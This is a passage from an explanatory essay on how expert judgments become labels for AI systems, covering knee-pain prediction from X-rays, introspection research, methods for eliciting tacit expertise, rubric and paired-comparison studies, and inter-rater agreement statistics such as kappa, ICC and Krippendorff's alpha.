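Their heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a prediction, are weaker evidence. Their published example highlighted the area around the joint, but Fraser notes that the bean predictions came with spurious heatmaps too. *Mask of Truth*, a study of shortcuts in medical imaging, warns that a network can focus on the right region of an eye photograph without using the right feature.

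A network could also use race itself as a shortcut. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* describes how networks can recognise a patient's race from chest X-rays and other scans. A knee network that recognised race could learn to predict more pain for Black patients. Adjusting for its predictions would then shrink the gap without revealing anything about knees. The network would also reproduce any difference in how groups use the pain scale.

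Pierson and colleagues found that the predictions still tracked pain after they adjusted for race, income and education. The network must therefore have learned something besides race, but recognising race could still account for part of the 43%. Suppose the predictions are 5 points worse for Black patients on average, 3 because of joint damage and 2 because the network recognises race. The predictions would still track pain within each group because of the damage. If each predicted point matched a point of reported pain, adjusting for the predictions would remove all 5 points from the gap, including the 2 that came from recognising race.

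Another of their experiments answers the objection better. They retrained the network without any Black patients, so it could not learn that Black patients report more pain. Its predictions still accounted for roughly 21% of the gap, 2.3 times as much as the grades did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse sets of patients accounted for 4.9 times as much as the grades. Pierson and colleagues attribute this improvement to the diversity of the patients, from whom the networks may have learned about damage that is more common in Black patients, but recognising race could produce the same improvement. The objection therefore doesn't explain about half of the original effect, and the source of the rest is uncertain.

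### Later studies of knee pain

Later studies support parts of the finding, but the 43% figure still seems to rest on one research programme. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Medical Image Embeddings for Knee Pain Score Prediction*, Chavoshi, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) worked with 33,138 X-rays of patients at Emory University. Their models predicted pain on a scale from 0 to 10 with an average error of about 2 points, and the errors were similar across racial groups. The researchers did not test how much of a racial gap the predictions could explain.

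*Are There Racial Disparities in Knee Symptoms and Articular Cartilage Damage* examined patients having surgery on a torn meniscus, a pad of cartilage in the knee. Black and White patients still differed modestly in pain, function and cartilage damage after adjustment for other factors. Surgeons can see the cartilage during the operation, so the difference in damage fits the idea that some of the difference in pain has a physical cause.

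*Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes* (Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) sorted 20,030 Emory patients into three groups by age, osteoarthritis grade, pain and other illnesses. One group had far more pain than its grades suggested. Black patients made up 54% of this group, compared with 29% and 31% of the others. At any given time, patients in this group were about 27% less likely to have a knee replacement than those in the group with the most visible damage, after adjustment for grade, pain, age, sex and race.

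Alkhatatbeh and colleagues likened the high-pain group to patients whose nervous systems have become more sensitive to pain. They suggested early pain management and specialist referral for this group rather than repeated treatment of the joint. Pierson and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar mismatch. They calculated that replacing the grades with the network's predictions would raise the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for surgery from 11% to 22%. They had no data on whether surgery would help these patients.

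### Right about a feeling, wrong about its cause

Patients know that their knees hurt, but they can't tell from the pain whether it comes from cartilage, sensitised nerves or both. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people have little direct access to the causes of their own behaviour. In one of their studies, shoppers were asked to choose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row, which were in fact identical. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have had an effect.

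They also described an experiment in which people took increasingly strong electric shocks. Some had first swallowed a dummy pill that would supposedly cause palpitations and trembling. This group tolerated about four times as much current as people who had no such explanation for their symptoms, but few recalled blaming the pill.

Nisbett and Wilson found that outsiders who only heard a description of a situation often gave the same explanations as the people in it. They concluded that both groups relied on shared ideas about what usually causes what. They did not extend this conclusion to feelings, and acknowledged that people know their current sensations better than observers do. An annotator's preference for one chatbot reply can therefore be genuine even if her explanation of it is a guess.

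The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2008 that people often misjudge their current experience, even when they attend to it carefully. For example, many people believe they see a wide area in clear detail, but if they look straight ahead and slowly move a playing card in from the side, they can't identify it until it is close to the centre of view. A man may also sincerely deny being angry when his wife can tell that he is. Schwitzgebel thinks severe pain is unusually easy to introspect accurately. If he is right, survey answers about how lonely an app makes its users feel don't have the near-certainty of pain reports, especially since users must also judge whether the app is the cause.

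Memory introduces further errors. In a 1996 study by Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman, 154 patients rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy and then rated the total pain afterwards. The examinations lasted from four minutes to more than an hour, but their length had almost no effect on how much pain patients remembered. The later ratings mostly reflected the worst moment and the last few minutes. Suppose one patient's ratings are 2, 6 and 8, a total of 16, and another's are 2, 6, 8, 5 and 2, a total of 23. The second patient will probably remember less pain, despite her higher total, because her examination ended mildly.

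Redelmeier, Kahneman and Joel Katz tested this in a randomised trial of 682 patients, published in 2003. For half of them, doctors left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three extra minutes at the end, which caused only mild discomfort. These patients rated the whole examination 4.4 out of 10 for unpleasantness, compared with 4.9 for the others. They were also slightly more likely to come back for another colonoscopy.

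The right label depends on the decision it will be used for. A hospital that wants to reduce suffering during the examination needs pain ratings made during it, but one that wants to predict who will return might do better with ratings of remembered pain. Gautam and colleagues define lived experience as retrospective, emotional and contextual, so following their definition when building a dataset would favour remembered pain.

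A woman deciding whether to have a knee replacement is the best authority on how much her knee hurts, but not on whether the knee is the source, since arthritis of the hip can cause pain there. She also can't tell from her pain whether the operation would help. Afterwards she can say how the knee feels, but showing that the surgery made the difference would take a comparison with similar patients. Whether the chance of relief is worth the risk is a value judgment, and she has a strong claim to make it because she will live with the result.

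### What social position adds

People have not always given patients' reports the weight they deserve. In 2016, Kelly Hoffman and colleagues found that about half of a sample of white American medical students and residents believed at least one false claim about biological differences between races, such as that Black people have thicker skin. Those who did rated a Black patient's pain lower than a white patient's and recommended less accurate treatment.

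The philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. One of her examples is Tom Robinson in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a Black man whose truthful testimony a white jury rejects. An innocent mistake about someone's reliability doesn't count. Fricker wants hearers to correct for their own prejudice. This would give the speaker the credibility she deserves, but it would not make her word final.

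A dataset can preserve this kind of injustice. If a developer labels pain using clinicians' estimates, and the clinicians discounted some patients' reports, those low estimates become the correct answers.

Standpoint theorists make a bolder claim, that people in a subordinate social position can be better placed than others to understand some parts of society. The philosopher Alison Wylie (2003) illustrates this with Blanche White, a Black domestic worker in a detective novel by Barbara Neely. Blanche has to understand her employers to keep her job, while they don't need to know much about her.

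Sandra Harding, one of the theory's main proponents, advises researchers to start their questions from the lives of marginalised people and to examine their own assumptions as critically as they examine the people they study. She calls this strong objectivity. The knee study fits her advice because Pierson and colleagues asked whether the grades were at fault. Earlier researchers had mostly treated the grades as an objective measure of damage and looked outside the knee for the remaining causes of pain.

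One objection is that members of a group disagree. A joke that hurts one bereaved person may be a relief to another. Even where demographic groups give different labels on average, a developer who hires one annotator from each group gets individual opinions, not the groups' views. Another objection is that people harmed by an arrangement don't automatically understand how it works. They sometimes accept prejudices against their own group or blame themselves for problems that others share.

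Wylie builds both objections into her version of the theory. She denies that a social group has a fixed essence, or that its members gain better knowledge just by belonging to it. Their position gives them access to certain evidence, but a standpoint is a critical understanding they have to work for, often by comparing experiences. Whether it gives them an advantage depends on the question.

A wheelchair user's report that a route is impassable deserves weight because she has tried such routes, and anyone can check it by going there with her. If she adds that the city neglects its ramps because officials ignore disabled people, she is making a claim about causes. After years of complaints and conversations with other wheelchair users, she may have better evidence for that claim than the officials do. She would still need to test it against other explanations, such as a lack of money, by looking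 at what the city spent on its other pavements.

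## How tacit judgment is elicited

In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) retells the story of a radiologist, famous for his diagnoses, who was asked why he thought a shadow on an X-ray was a cancer that had spread. He replied, "Because it looks like it!" Slovic contrasts him with experts who list dozens of factors and give a reason for each. Such a list may not describe what the expert actually does, even though it sounds more useful than the radiologist's answer.

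Elicitation means any procedure for drawing a judgment, or the basis for it, out of a person. These are the main ones:

| Procedure | What the expert does | What the researcher gets |
|---|---|---|
| Critical decision method | Goes back over one real case with an interviewer | A timeline, with the cues and options at each decision |
| Thinking aloud | Says what comes to mind while working | A transcript of the work in progress |
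| Paired comparison | Picks the better of two items, many times | A ranking |
| Policy capturing | Judges many cases that differ in known ways | A weight for each piece of information |

Interviews and thinking aloud depend on what experts can say. Paired comparison and policy capturing need only their choices.

### Asking experts to talk

Klein and his colleagues developed the critical decision method partly through interviews with fire commanders. The expert recounts a difficult case she handled, and the interviewer goes back over it with her to find the decision points. At each point he asks what she noticed, what she expected to happen and what else she considered. He finishes with what-if questions, such as asking a fire commander what she would have done if the smoke had been darker. Going back over particular incidents also helped neonatal nurses name the cues they used to recognize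 infection.

Interview answers depend on memory, and an interviewer can suggest ideas to the expert. The expert may also give a plausible explanation instead of the real one, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did. A cue from an interview is therefore a hypothesis, which researchers can test by checking whether it predicts infection in other infants.

An expert who thinks aloud as she works doesn't have to recall her reasoning later. Slovic describes how Benjamin Kleinmuntz recorded clinical psychologists and neurologists as they made diagnoses, then turned the recordings into a computer program that worked through a tree of questions. The method works best when the expert reasons in steps. If she recognises the answer at a glance, as the radiologist did, there is little to record.

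*BC Protocol* (2026), a paper on collecting expert reasoning to train language models, notes that engineers in the 1980s and 1990s used such methods to write if-then rules. Developers of language models want the reasoning itself, in ordinary language. They don't have to translate it into rules, but the expert still has to be able to put it into words.

### Choosing between two answers

In the 1920s the psychologist Louis Thurstone observed that people are more reliable at telling two things apart than at scoring one. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *JudgmentBench* with 51 lawyers who had a median of ten years' experience. The lawyers judged answers to 30 legal tasks, such as revising a clause in a client's favour. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the answers under instructions to make them excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including precision and depth of analysis.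 Each lawyer compared answers in pairs for some tasks and, for others, scored each answer against a rubric that legal experts had written for the task.

In the paired comparisons, the lawyers preferred the answer from the higher level 67% of the time. It scored higher on the rubric only 54% of the time, counting ties as half. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, against 4.7 for a rubric score.

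The difference grew when the researchers combined the judgments on each task into a ranking. The average correlation with the intended order was 0.91 for rankings from paired comparisons and 0.15 for rankings from rubric scores. Combining judgments helps because each pair of levels got about 17 comparisons per task. If each lawyer independently has a two-in-three chance of being right, the majority of 17 will be right about 92% of the time.

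The better answers also tended to be longer. Yang and colleagues had lawyers judge 300 pairs in which the weaker answer had been rewritten to reverse which one was longer. They estimated that about two thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. If that holds for all the comparisons, the 67% would fall to about 56% without the part associated with length. A longer legal answer may be better because it covers more, so favoring longer answers isn't necessarily a bias.

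*SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, also objects that the instructions made an answer better or worse in every respect at once. Real answers differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are designed to catch those differences. Nobody had checked these rubrics against graded answers either.

Yang and colleagues suggest that comparisons might pick up tacit qualities such as persuasive force, and also that comparing is easier than scoring. Their data fit the second explanation slightly better, because less experienced lawyers also benefited and the most senior benefited least.

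### Working out the weights from the decisions

Policy capturing fits a regression to a person's judgments. *Determinants of linear judgment* gives the usual form:

Judgment = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₖXₖ + ε

Each X is a cue, such as a patient's pulse. Each β is the weight the person gives to that cue, and ε is the part of the judgment the cues don't explain. Goldberg fitted the same kind of formula to his psychologists' judgments to see how well it predicted diagnoses. In policy capturing, the researcher studies the weights themselves.

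Suppose a nurse rates how worried she would be, from 0 to 10, about eight invented patients who cover every combination of three signs:

| Fast pulse | Low blood pressure | Confusion | Her rating | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | No | No | 1 | 2 |
| No | Yes | No | 3 | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 5 | 4 |
| No | No | Yes | 6 | 6 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 8 | 7 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 8 | 8 |
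| Yes | Yes | Yes | 8 | 9 |

The four patients with a fast pulse have an average rating of 5.5 and the other four average 4.5, so the weight for pulse is 1. The same calculation gives 2 for low blood pressure (6 minus 4) and 5 for confusion (7.5 minus 2.5). The fitted formula is therefore:

Worry = 1 + 1 × fast pulse + 2 × low blood pressure + 5 × confusion

Each sign counts as 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not. The formula accounts for 94% of the variation in her ratings and never differs from them by more than a point.

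The researcher now asks the nurse to divide 100 points among the signs according to how much each one affected her ratings. She gives 50 to pulse, 30 to blood pressure and 20 to confusion. The fitted weights, scaled to total 100, are 12.5 for pulse, 25 for blood pressure and 62.5 for confusion. She believes she relies most on pulse, but confusion changes her ratings five times as much.

Invented patients are useful because in real ones the signs tend to occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. But the weight doctors give each sign depends on how the researcher sets up the cases. If a "fast" pulse meant 160 beats a minute instead of 110, it would probably count for more. The weights also depend on the question. In *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, Irish family doctors assessed people with back pain. They gave more weight to current pain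 and mobility when judging how severe a case was, and more to the patient's motivation when judging the risk of later disability.

*Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use* notes that a formula that fits well does not necessarily describe what the person was thinking. Such a formula also can't reveal a cue the researcher left out. If the nurse relies on the colour of a patient's skin, the regression will miss it unless the descriptions mention skin. The nurse might mention it in an interview, which is a good reason to hold one first.

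### How well people know their own weights

Slovic compared two stockbrokers' stated weights with weights fitted to their ratings. Broker A chose 11 factors that he considered the minimum for judging a share, including dividend yield and the trend in profits. Both brokers then rated 128 invented companies and divided 100 points among the factors to state their weights. Broker A's stated weights were very close to the fitted ones, and Broker B's were less accurate.

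Slovic also calculated each factor's share of the variation in the ratings, and by that measure both brokers seemed to have a poor sense of how they weighted the factors. This measure squares the effects, which exaggerates the differences between them. In the nurse's case, squaring 1, 2 and 5 would give confusion 83% of the total instead of 62.5%. A gap between stated and fitted weights can therefore come partly from the researcher's choice of statistic.

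Broker A had given an elaborate reason for including each factor, yet five of the 11 had no significant effect on their own. Four of those five mattered in combination with another factor. For example, he liked a high dividend when profit margins were falling but not when they were rising. When Slovic showed him this pattern on a graph, he explained that a high dividend compensates for poor earnings, but that a growing company should be investing its money instead. The explanation makes sense, but he may have come up with it only after seeing the graph.

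More recent evidence suggests that people often know their own weights well. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, and then said how much each of nine features had mattered to them. The correlation between each person's stated weights and the weights fitted to their choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes. About half the people choosing homes had used only one feature, which is easy to report, but the correlations for the rest still averaged 0.75 and 0.82.

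Other participants, who saw all of someone's choices and earned a bonus for accuracy, guessed the weights less accurately than the person who had made the choices. This counts against Nisbett and Wilson's view that people explain their own behaviour no better than outsiders could, at least for choices of this kind. But the features were listed on the screen, and the people choosing had been told to pay attention to how they chose. They were also expressing their own preferences, which takes no special skill. It is harder for an expert to explain a judgment that relies on a cue she has no name for.

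### What radiologists' labels left out

A label records a verdict but not how the judge reached it. To study what happens when a hospital relies on such labels, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, 2021) spent 11 months at a large American hospital where managers who were also radiologists were evaluating five AI tools.

All five tools disappointed the managers when the hospital tried them on its own cases, even though their published scores were impressive. The tool that estimated children's bone age from hand X-rays had scored 0.989, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The tool that outlined brain tumours included half the scalp in one image.

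To find an explanation, the managers compared how the labels were made with how radiologists work. A radiologist who is unsure can look at earlier images, request another type of scan or a biopsy, or discuss the case with colleagues. The managers learned that the radiologists who labelled cases for a mammogram tool had not looked at earlier images, because the developers wanted a fair comparison with software that was given only one image. In clinical work, failing to check earlier images would count as malpractice. Lebovitz and colleagues identified these ways of handling uncertainty as the know-how missing from the labels.

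The missing know-how may explain why the tools disappointed, but the hospital's trials can't establish this, because they also relied mainly on experts' labels. For example, the standard for bone age was the average of two local radiologists' estimates, so a tool that had matched one group of experts failed to match another, perhaps because the two groups used different reference atlases. The brain tumour tool was trained on research-quality images, which were cleaner than the hospital's. The published scores for the two breast cancer tools were based on biopsies, or on biopsies and a year's follow-up, so know-how missing from expert labels can't fully explain why those tools disappointed.

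The hospital still moved ahead with three of the tools. One manager, discussing the brain tumour tool, said almost anything would improve on the existing way of measuring tumours. Another tool only moved urgent chest X-rays up the queue, and a radiologist would still read every X-ray. A tool trained on uncertain labels can be worth having if the alternative is poor or a person checks its output.

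### Adding experts' stated criteria to a model

If labels leave out the reasoning, developers could ask the experts for it. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried this with nine experts who had scored patent-based business proposals on six qualities, including technical validity, innovativeness and market size. Three of the experts worked in language technology research and six in the IT industry. In a later questionnaire, they described their backgrounds, explained how they assigned scores and gave reasons for their scores on some examples.

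For each expert, the researchers adapted a language model to predict that person's scores. They used AlphaEdit, a method designed to change selected parts of a model without altering the rest. One version used only the expert's background, a second added her stated criteria, and a third also added her reasoning about the examples. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the expert's score exactly.

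Adding the criteria lowered the match for seven of the nine experts, raised it for one and left it unchanged for one. The match fell by about 3 percentage points on average, and the largest fall was from about 32% to 18%. Adding the reasoning as well produced a lower match for seven experts than using their backgrounds alone.

Lin and colleagues suggest that part of the experts' judgment was tacit, so their stated criteria described it badly. They also point out that the experts wrote the criteria after scoring and may have been rationalising. Both explanations assume that the model could have made good use of accurate criteria, which is doubtful. The model had only 8 billion parameters, and no version of it matched an expert's scores even half the time. The researchers also tried only one editing method, and earlier work on editing had mostly changed facts rather than standards of judgment.

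The count of seven falls also makes the pattern look stronger than it is. Judging by the percentages, two of them probably came from one changed answer each. If the criteria made no difference, chance alone would produce a split of seven to one or more uneven, in either direction, about 7% of the time. The experiment is a reason to test stated criteria before relying on them, but weak evidence that experts can't state what they know.

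### Turning interviews into shared standards

Goldfarb and colleagues had more success with experts' explanations, although they measured success differently. All five authors are at Forum AI, which sells this kind of evaluation, so they have a commercial interest in showing that it works.

Interviewers conducted several hundred hours of interviews with senior practitioners in various fields. Drawing on Klein's work, they asked the experts about particular AI answers instead of general principles. For each answer, they asked which cues the expert had noticed, what the expert was comparing it with, and what would have changed the expert's verdict. A small in-house group turned the transcripts into written standards and revised them until outside experts could apply them consistently.

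The first test was on AI answers about the news. One standard sorts the sources an answer cites into six types, such as scholarly, journalistic and commercial. Another flags outlets whose editorial line the state controls. It flags the Russian broadcaster RT, for example, but not the BBC, which is publicly funded but editorially independent.

Two experts who had not helped write the standards applied them separately to about 150 sources. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Alpha was 0.83 for the type of source and 0.69 for state control, both above the company's target of 0.67. It was 0.72 for whether an answer was politically neutral and 0.65, just below the target, for which way an answer leaned.

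Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to write their own rubrics for source quality without expert help. The agents' rankings of sources correlated with the experts' at 0.27 and 0.59, compared with 0.76 for an automated judge that used Forum AI's standards. The researchers take this as evidence that expert reasoning explains the difference. But the experts had produced their labels by applying those standards, which the agents had never seen, so the agents' lower correlations may only mean that they failed to guess the standards.

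### How agreement can rise while judgment is lost

The two studies are compatible. Lin and colleagues tested whether stated criteria help predict the scores an expert gives on her own. Goldfarb and colleagues tested whether two experts give the same labels when both follow the same criteria. A shared rubric can produce that agreement by replacing each expert's judgment with a rule.

Suppose two editors decide which of 20 sources they would trust. One is suspicious of think tanks and the other isn't, and they agree on only 12. Their employer then asks them to flag a source only if a government controls its editorial line, and they agree on 19. They agree more often because the new question doesn't depend on their opinions of think tanks, which haven't changed.

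Forum AI's process could have this effect even if nobody intends it. The company treats persistent disagreement about a standard as a likely sign of unclear wording, and revises the standard. That is often right, but if one expert disagreed because she had noticed something she couldn't put into words, the revision may remove the only trace of it. The company recognises that some disagreements are reasonable and refers those to a larger group, but it still ends up with a single label, by majority vote if necessary.

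The subject matter also helps explain the different results. Anyone can look up who owns a news outlet, and Goldfarb and colleagues say source quality was the easiest of their standards to encode. Judging how innovative a business idea is depends much more on taste and knowledge of the market. In Lin's study, the edited models matched experts' scores for technical validity 36% of the time on average, but only 4% for innovativeness.

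Replacing judgment with a rule can be an improvement, as it was with Goldberg's formulas. People can also inspect and criticize a written standard in a way they can't with an expert's hunch. Discarding part of the judgment matters only if that part contained something true about the target.

### How to tell whether the tacit part survived

To find out what a set of standards leaves out of experts' judgment, a researcher needs verdicts the experts gave before they saw the standards. Goldfarb and colleagues don't report a comparison with such verdicts. The researcher could then ask capable people from outside the field to judge new cases using the standards. If the outsiders match the experts' unaided verdicts about as well as the experts match their own on a second reading, the standards have probably captured most of the judgment. A perfect match isn't a reasonable target, since Lin's experts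 changed most of their scores when they repeated some of the work three months later.

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, did something similar with maths tutoring. Other researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and written a three-step guide to answering a pupil's mistake. Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o write another guide from 320 conversations showing how novices and experts had replied. About 90 people with no experience of tutoring maths then wrote replies using each guide. On a scale from 0 to 10, those with the interview-based guide scored about 0.4 points below the experts on average, and those with GPT-4o's guide scored about the same as the experts.

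Experts' behaviour may contain useful information that interviews miss. But GPT-4o's guide lost its advantage over the interview-based guide when it was also limited to three steps, so the interview-based guide may have done worse because of its format. GPT-4o's guide mainly helped people write more caring replies, and GPT-4o also scored the replies, so a high score doesn't mean that a novice replied as an expert would have.

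A more direct test uses pairs of answers with the same rubric score. The researcher asks several experts, without showing them the rubric, which answer in each pair is better. If the experts keep agreeing, they are responding to something the rubric omits. That could be something valuable or something as superficial as length, so an interviewer should return to those pairs and ask the experts what they noticed.

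When a judgment is a forecast, later events can show whether the part that elicitation left out is useful, as they did for the emergency physicians. Suppose a hospital turns interviews with its nurses into a checklist, then finds 30 pairs of patients with equal scores in which one patient got worse and the other didn't. If a nurse's unaided judgment, recorded in advance, correctly picked the patient who got worse in 24 of the pairs, the checklist has missed something important. An editor's judgment that an article is unfair can't be tested this way because it isn't a forecast.

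## How far judges agree with one another and with themselves

When no later event can test a judgment, as with an editor's view that an article is unfair, developers usually ask other people to judge the same case. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes three kinds of reliability that the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff distinguished. Stability means that a person gives the same answer when she sees a case again. Reproducibility means that different people give the same answer, and accuracy means that the answers match a given standard. An annotator with low stability can't consistently match her colleagues or the standard, because her own answers keep changing.

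Researchers don't need an answer key to measure how far judges agree with themselves and with one another, but many don't report these measurements. The Hindustan Times' *Human gold standards are built, not given* cites an analysis of 284 papers that evaluated long AI-written texts. More than half of the papers did not report whether their human reviewers agreed.

### Correcting agreement for chance

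Suppose two raters read the same 100 chatbot replies, each calls 90 of them safe, and they agree on 84. That is only two percentage points more agreement than they would be expected to reach by chance. If each had called 90% of the replies safe at random, both would have called a reply safe 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and unsafe 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), for a total of 82% agreement.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the raters achieved:

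Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

An agreement score corrected for chance is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. The low score here reflects real disagreement about which replies were unsafe. Both raters judged 82 replies safe and 2 unsafe, and each flagged 8 that the other passed. They therefore agreed on only 2 of the 18 replies that at least one of them flagged.

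The score depends heavily on how one estimates chance agreement. Another statistic, Gwet's AC1, assumes that raters agree by luck less often when nearly all cases belong to one category. It puts chance agreement at 18% for these replies and gives a score of 0.80. Neither calculation is wrong, so a single published figure is hard to interpret without the raw counts.

Kappa suits categories. For scores on a numerical scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated. A common version is:

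ICC = variance between replies / (variance between replies + variance between raters + remaining variance)

Krippendorff's alpha works with categories or scores, any number of raters, and missing ratings:

Alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

For scores, the observed disagreement can be the average squared difference between two ratings of the same reply. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the dataset.

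The ICC and alpha can give very different impressions of the same ratings. If one rater scores four replies 4, 4, 4 and 5, and another scores them 2, 2, 2 and 3, they agree on which reply is best, but the first always scores two points higher. The ICC is 0.11. The observed disagreement is 4 (two points, squared) and the expected disagreement is about 2.7, so alpha is −0.47. Alpha can therefore be negative even when raters rank the replies in the same order.

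### Bias and three kinds of noise

To improve a set of judgments, a developer needs to know what kind of disagreement it contains. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide error into parts in their book *Noise* (2021). Bias is the average error, and noise is the unwanted variation around that average:

Mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Noise² = level noise² + pattern noise² + occasion noise²

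In this invented example, two nurses estimate how many days two patients will stay in hospital. A month later they see the same files again, without the names, and make new estimates.

| Patient | Actual stay | Nurse A, first time | Nurse A, second time | Nurse B, first time | Nurse B, second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 11 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Q | 10 | 11 | 13 | 11 | 9 |

The eight estimates average 9 days and the actual stays average 8, so the bias is 1 day. Level noise is how much judges' overall averages vary. Nurse A averages 11 days and Nurse B averages 7, so each is 2 days from the overall average of 9, and level noise squared is 4.

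Pattern noise arises when judges react differently to particular cases. Nurse A's estimates are on average 4 days higher than Nurse B's, but they are 6 days higher for patient P and 2 days higher for patient Q. Each nurse's average for each patient is 1 day away from what her overall level would predict for that patient, so pattern noise squared is 1. Occasion noise is a judge's disagreement with herself. Every estimate in the table is 1 day from that nurse's own average for that patient, which adds another 1 to the total squared noise.

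The total is 1 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 7, which equals the average of the eight squared errors. The nurses could remove more than half of that total by agreeing on a common baseline.

The nurses' estimates were enough to calculate the noise, but calculating the bias also required the actual stays, so agreement alone can't reveal shared errors. Separating pattern noise from occasion noise required more than one estimate per patient from each nurse.

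*Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) reports that an annotator who was new to the project found stigma about mental illness in 66.7% of items, while two returning annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. If those percentages cover the same items, the new annotator disagreed with each of the others on at least 36.7% of them, however similarly they ranked the items. Exact agreement among the three annotators fell from 62% in the previous round to 39%. The percentages don't show whether the new annotator was too sensitive, the others had become too lenient, or they had different ideas of what counts as stigma.

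### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested the expectation that experts do better than ordinary annotators, especially when the stakes are high and they have a detailed rubric. Three certified psychiatrists evaluated 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. The messages covered ten kinds of risk, such as supporting suicidal thoughts, colluding with delusions and punishing behaviour linked to ADHD, and varied in severity and in how openly the writer described the problem. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 wrote 90 replies each.

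The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together going through the rubric and practising on other examples. Each then scored every reply alone on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written it.

| Factor | ICC | Alpha | Average score, A | Average score, B | Average score, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | −0.20 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
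| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | −0.01 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 0.00 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.07 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.20 | −0.02 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 0.06 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.27 | 0.13 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.21 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Every factor had an ICC below 0.40, which is poor by a common guideline. Krippendorff advised against drawing conclusions from data with an alpha below 0.67, and no factor came close to that. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores would raise the ICC to between 0.22 and 0.56, depending on the factor.

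Judges disagreed more on some of the most dangerous subjects. Ratings of replies about hallucinations were on average 0.602 points from their mean, compared with 0.598 for suicide, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. Jafari and colleagues say disagreement was greatest for suicide and self-harm, but in their figures it was slightly greater for hallucinations than for suicide. The gap between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but that p-value makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is, because the two categories come from near opposite ends of a list of ten.

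In interviews after the ratings, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed replies that couldn't. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would seek help, and considered a safe but cold reply a failure if it made the person close the chat. Psychiatrist C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances. Because an AI system has little information about these, C wanted it to state explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional.

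Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects coherent clinical outlooks that more training or discussion could not reconcile. They argue that an average of the three scores would represent nobody's clinical judgment.

### How much of the disagreement was about values

The scores for boundaries support that conclusion most strongly, but they also show its weakness. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 on this factor, while A used 3, 4 and 5. This gap between their levels is the more likely cause of the negative alpha, as in the example of the two raters who always differed by two points. Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others systematically scored it low, but the ICC for boundaries is positive, so the psychiatrists ranked the replies slightly alike.

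The rubric may have caused part of that gap. It defines a 2 as a reply that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans, and a 4 as one that states its role clearly and recommends professional care when needed. Many replies probably fit neither description. If a chatbot suggests seeing a doctor and makes no diagnosis, but never mentions that it is an AI, a rater has to decide whether the referral or the missing disclaimer matters more. C gave priority to the disclaimer and A to the referral.

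Asking the psychiatrists two separate questions, "Does the reply say that it comes from an AI?" and "Does it recommend professional help?", would probably have produced much better agreement. They would still have disagreed about whether a disclaimer is necessary, but the dataset would have shown exactly what they disagreed about.

The harm scores also cast doubt on the description of C as the strictest judge. Jafari and colleagues' rubric defines a 5 as no foreseeable harm, but they interpret C's harm scores, the highest among the three psychiatrists, as showing that C saw the most potential harm. If C followed the rubric, C saw less harm in the replies than the other two did, yet still gave them the lowest marks for empathy and boundaries. That combination is possible, but it doesn't fit the researchers' description of C as consistently stricter.

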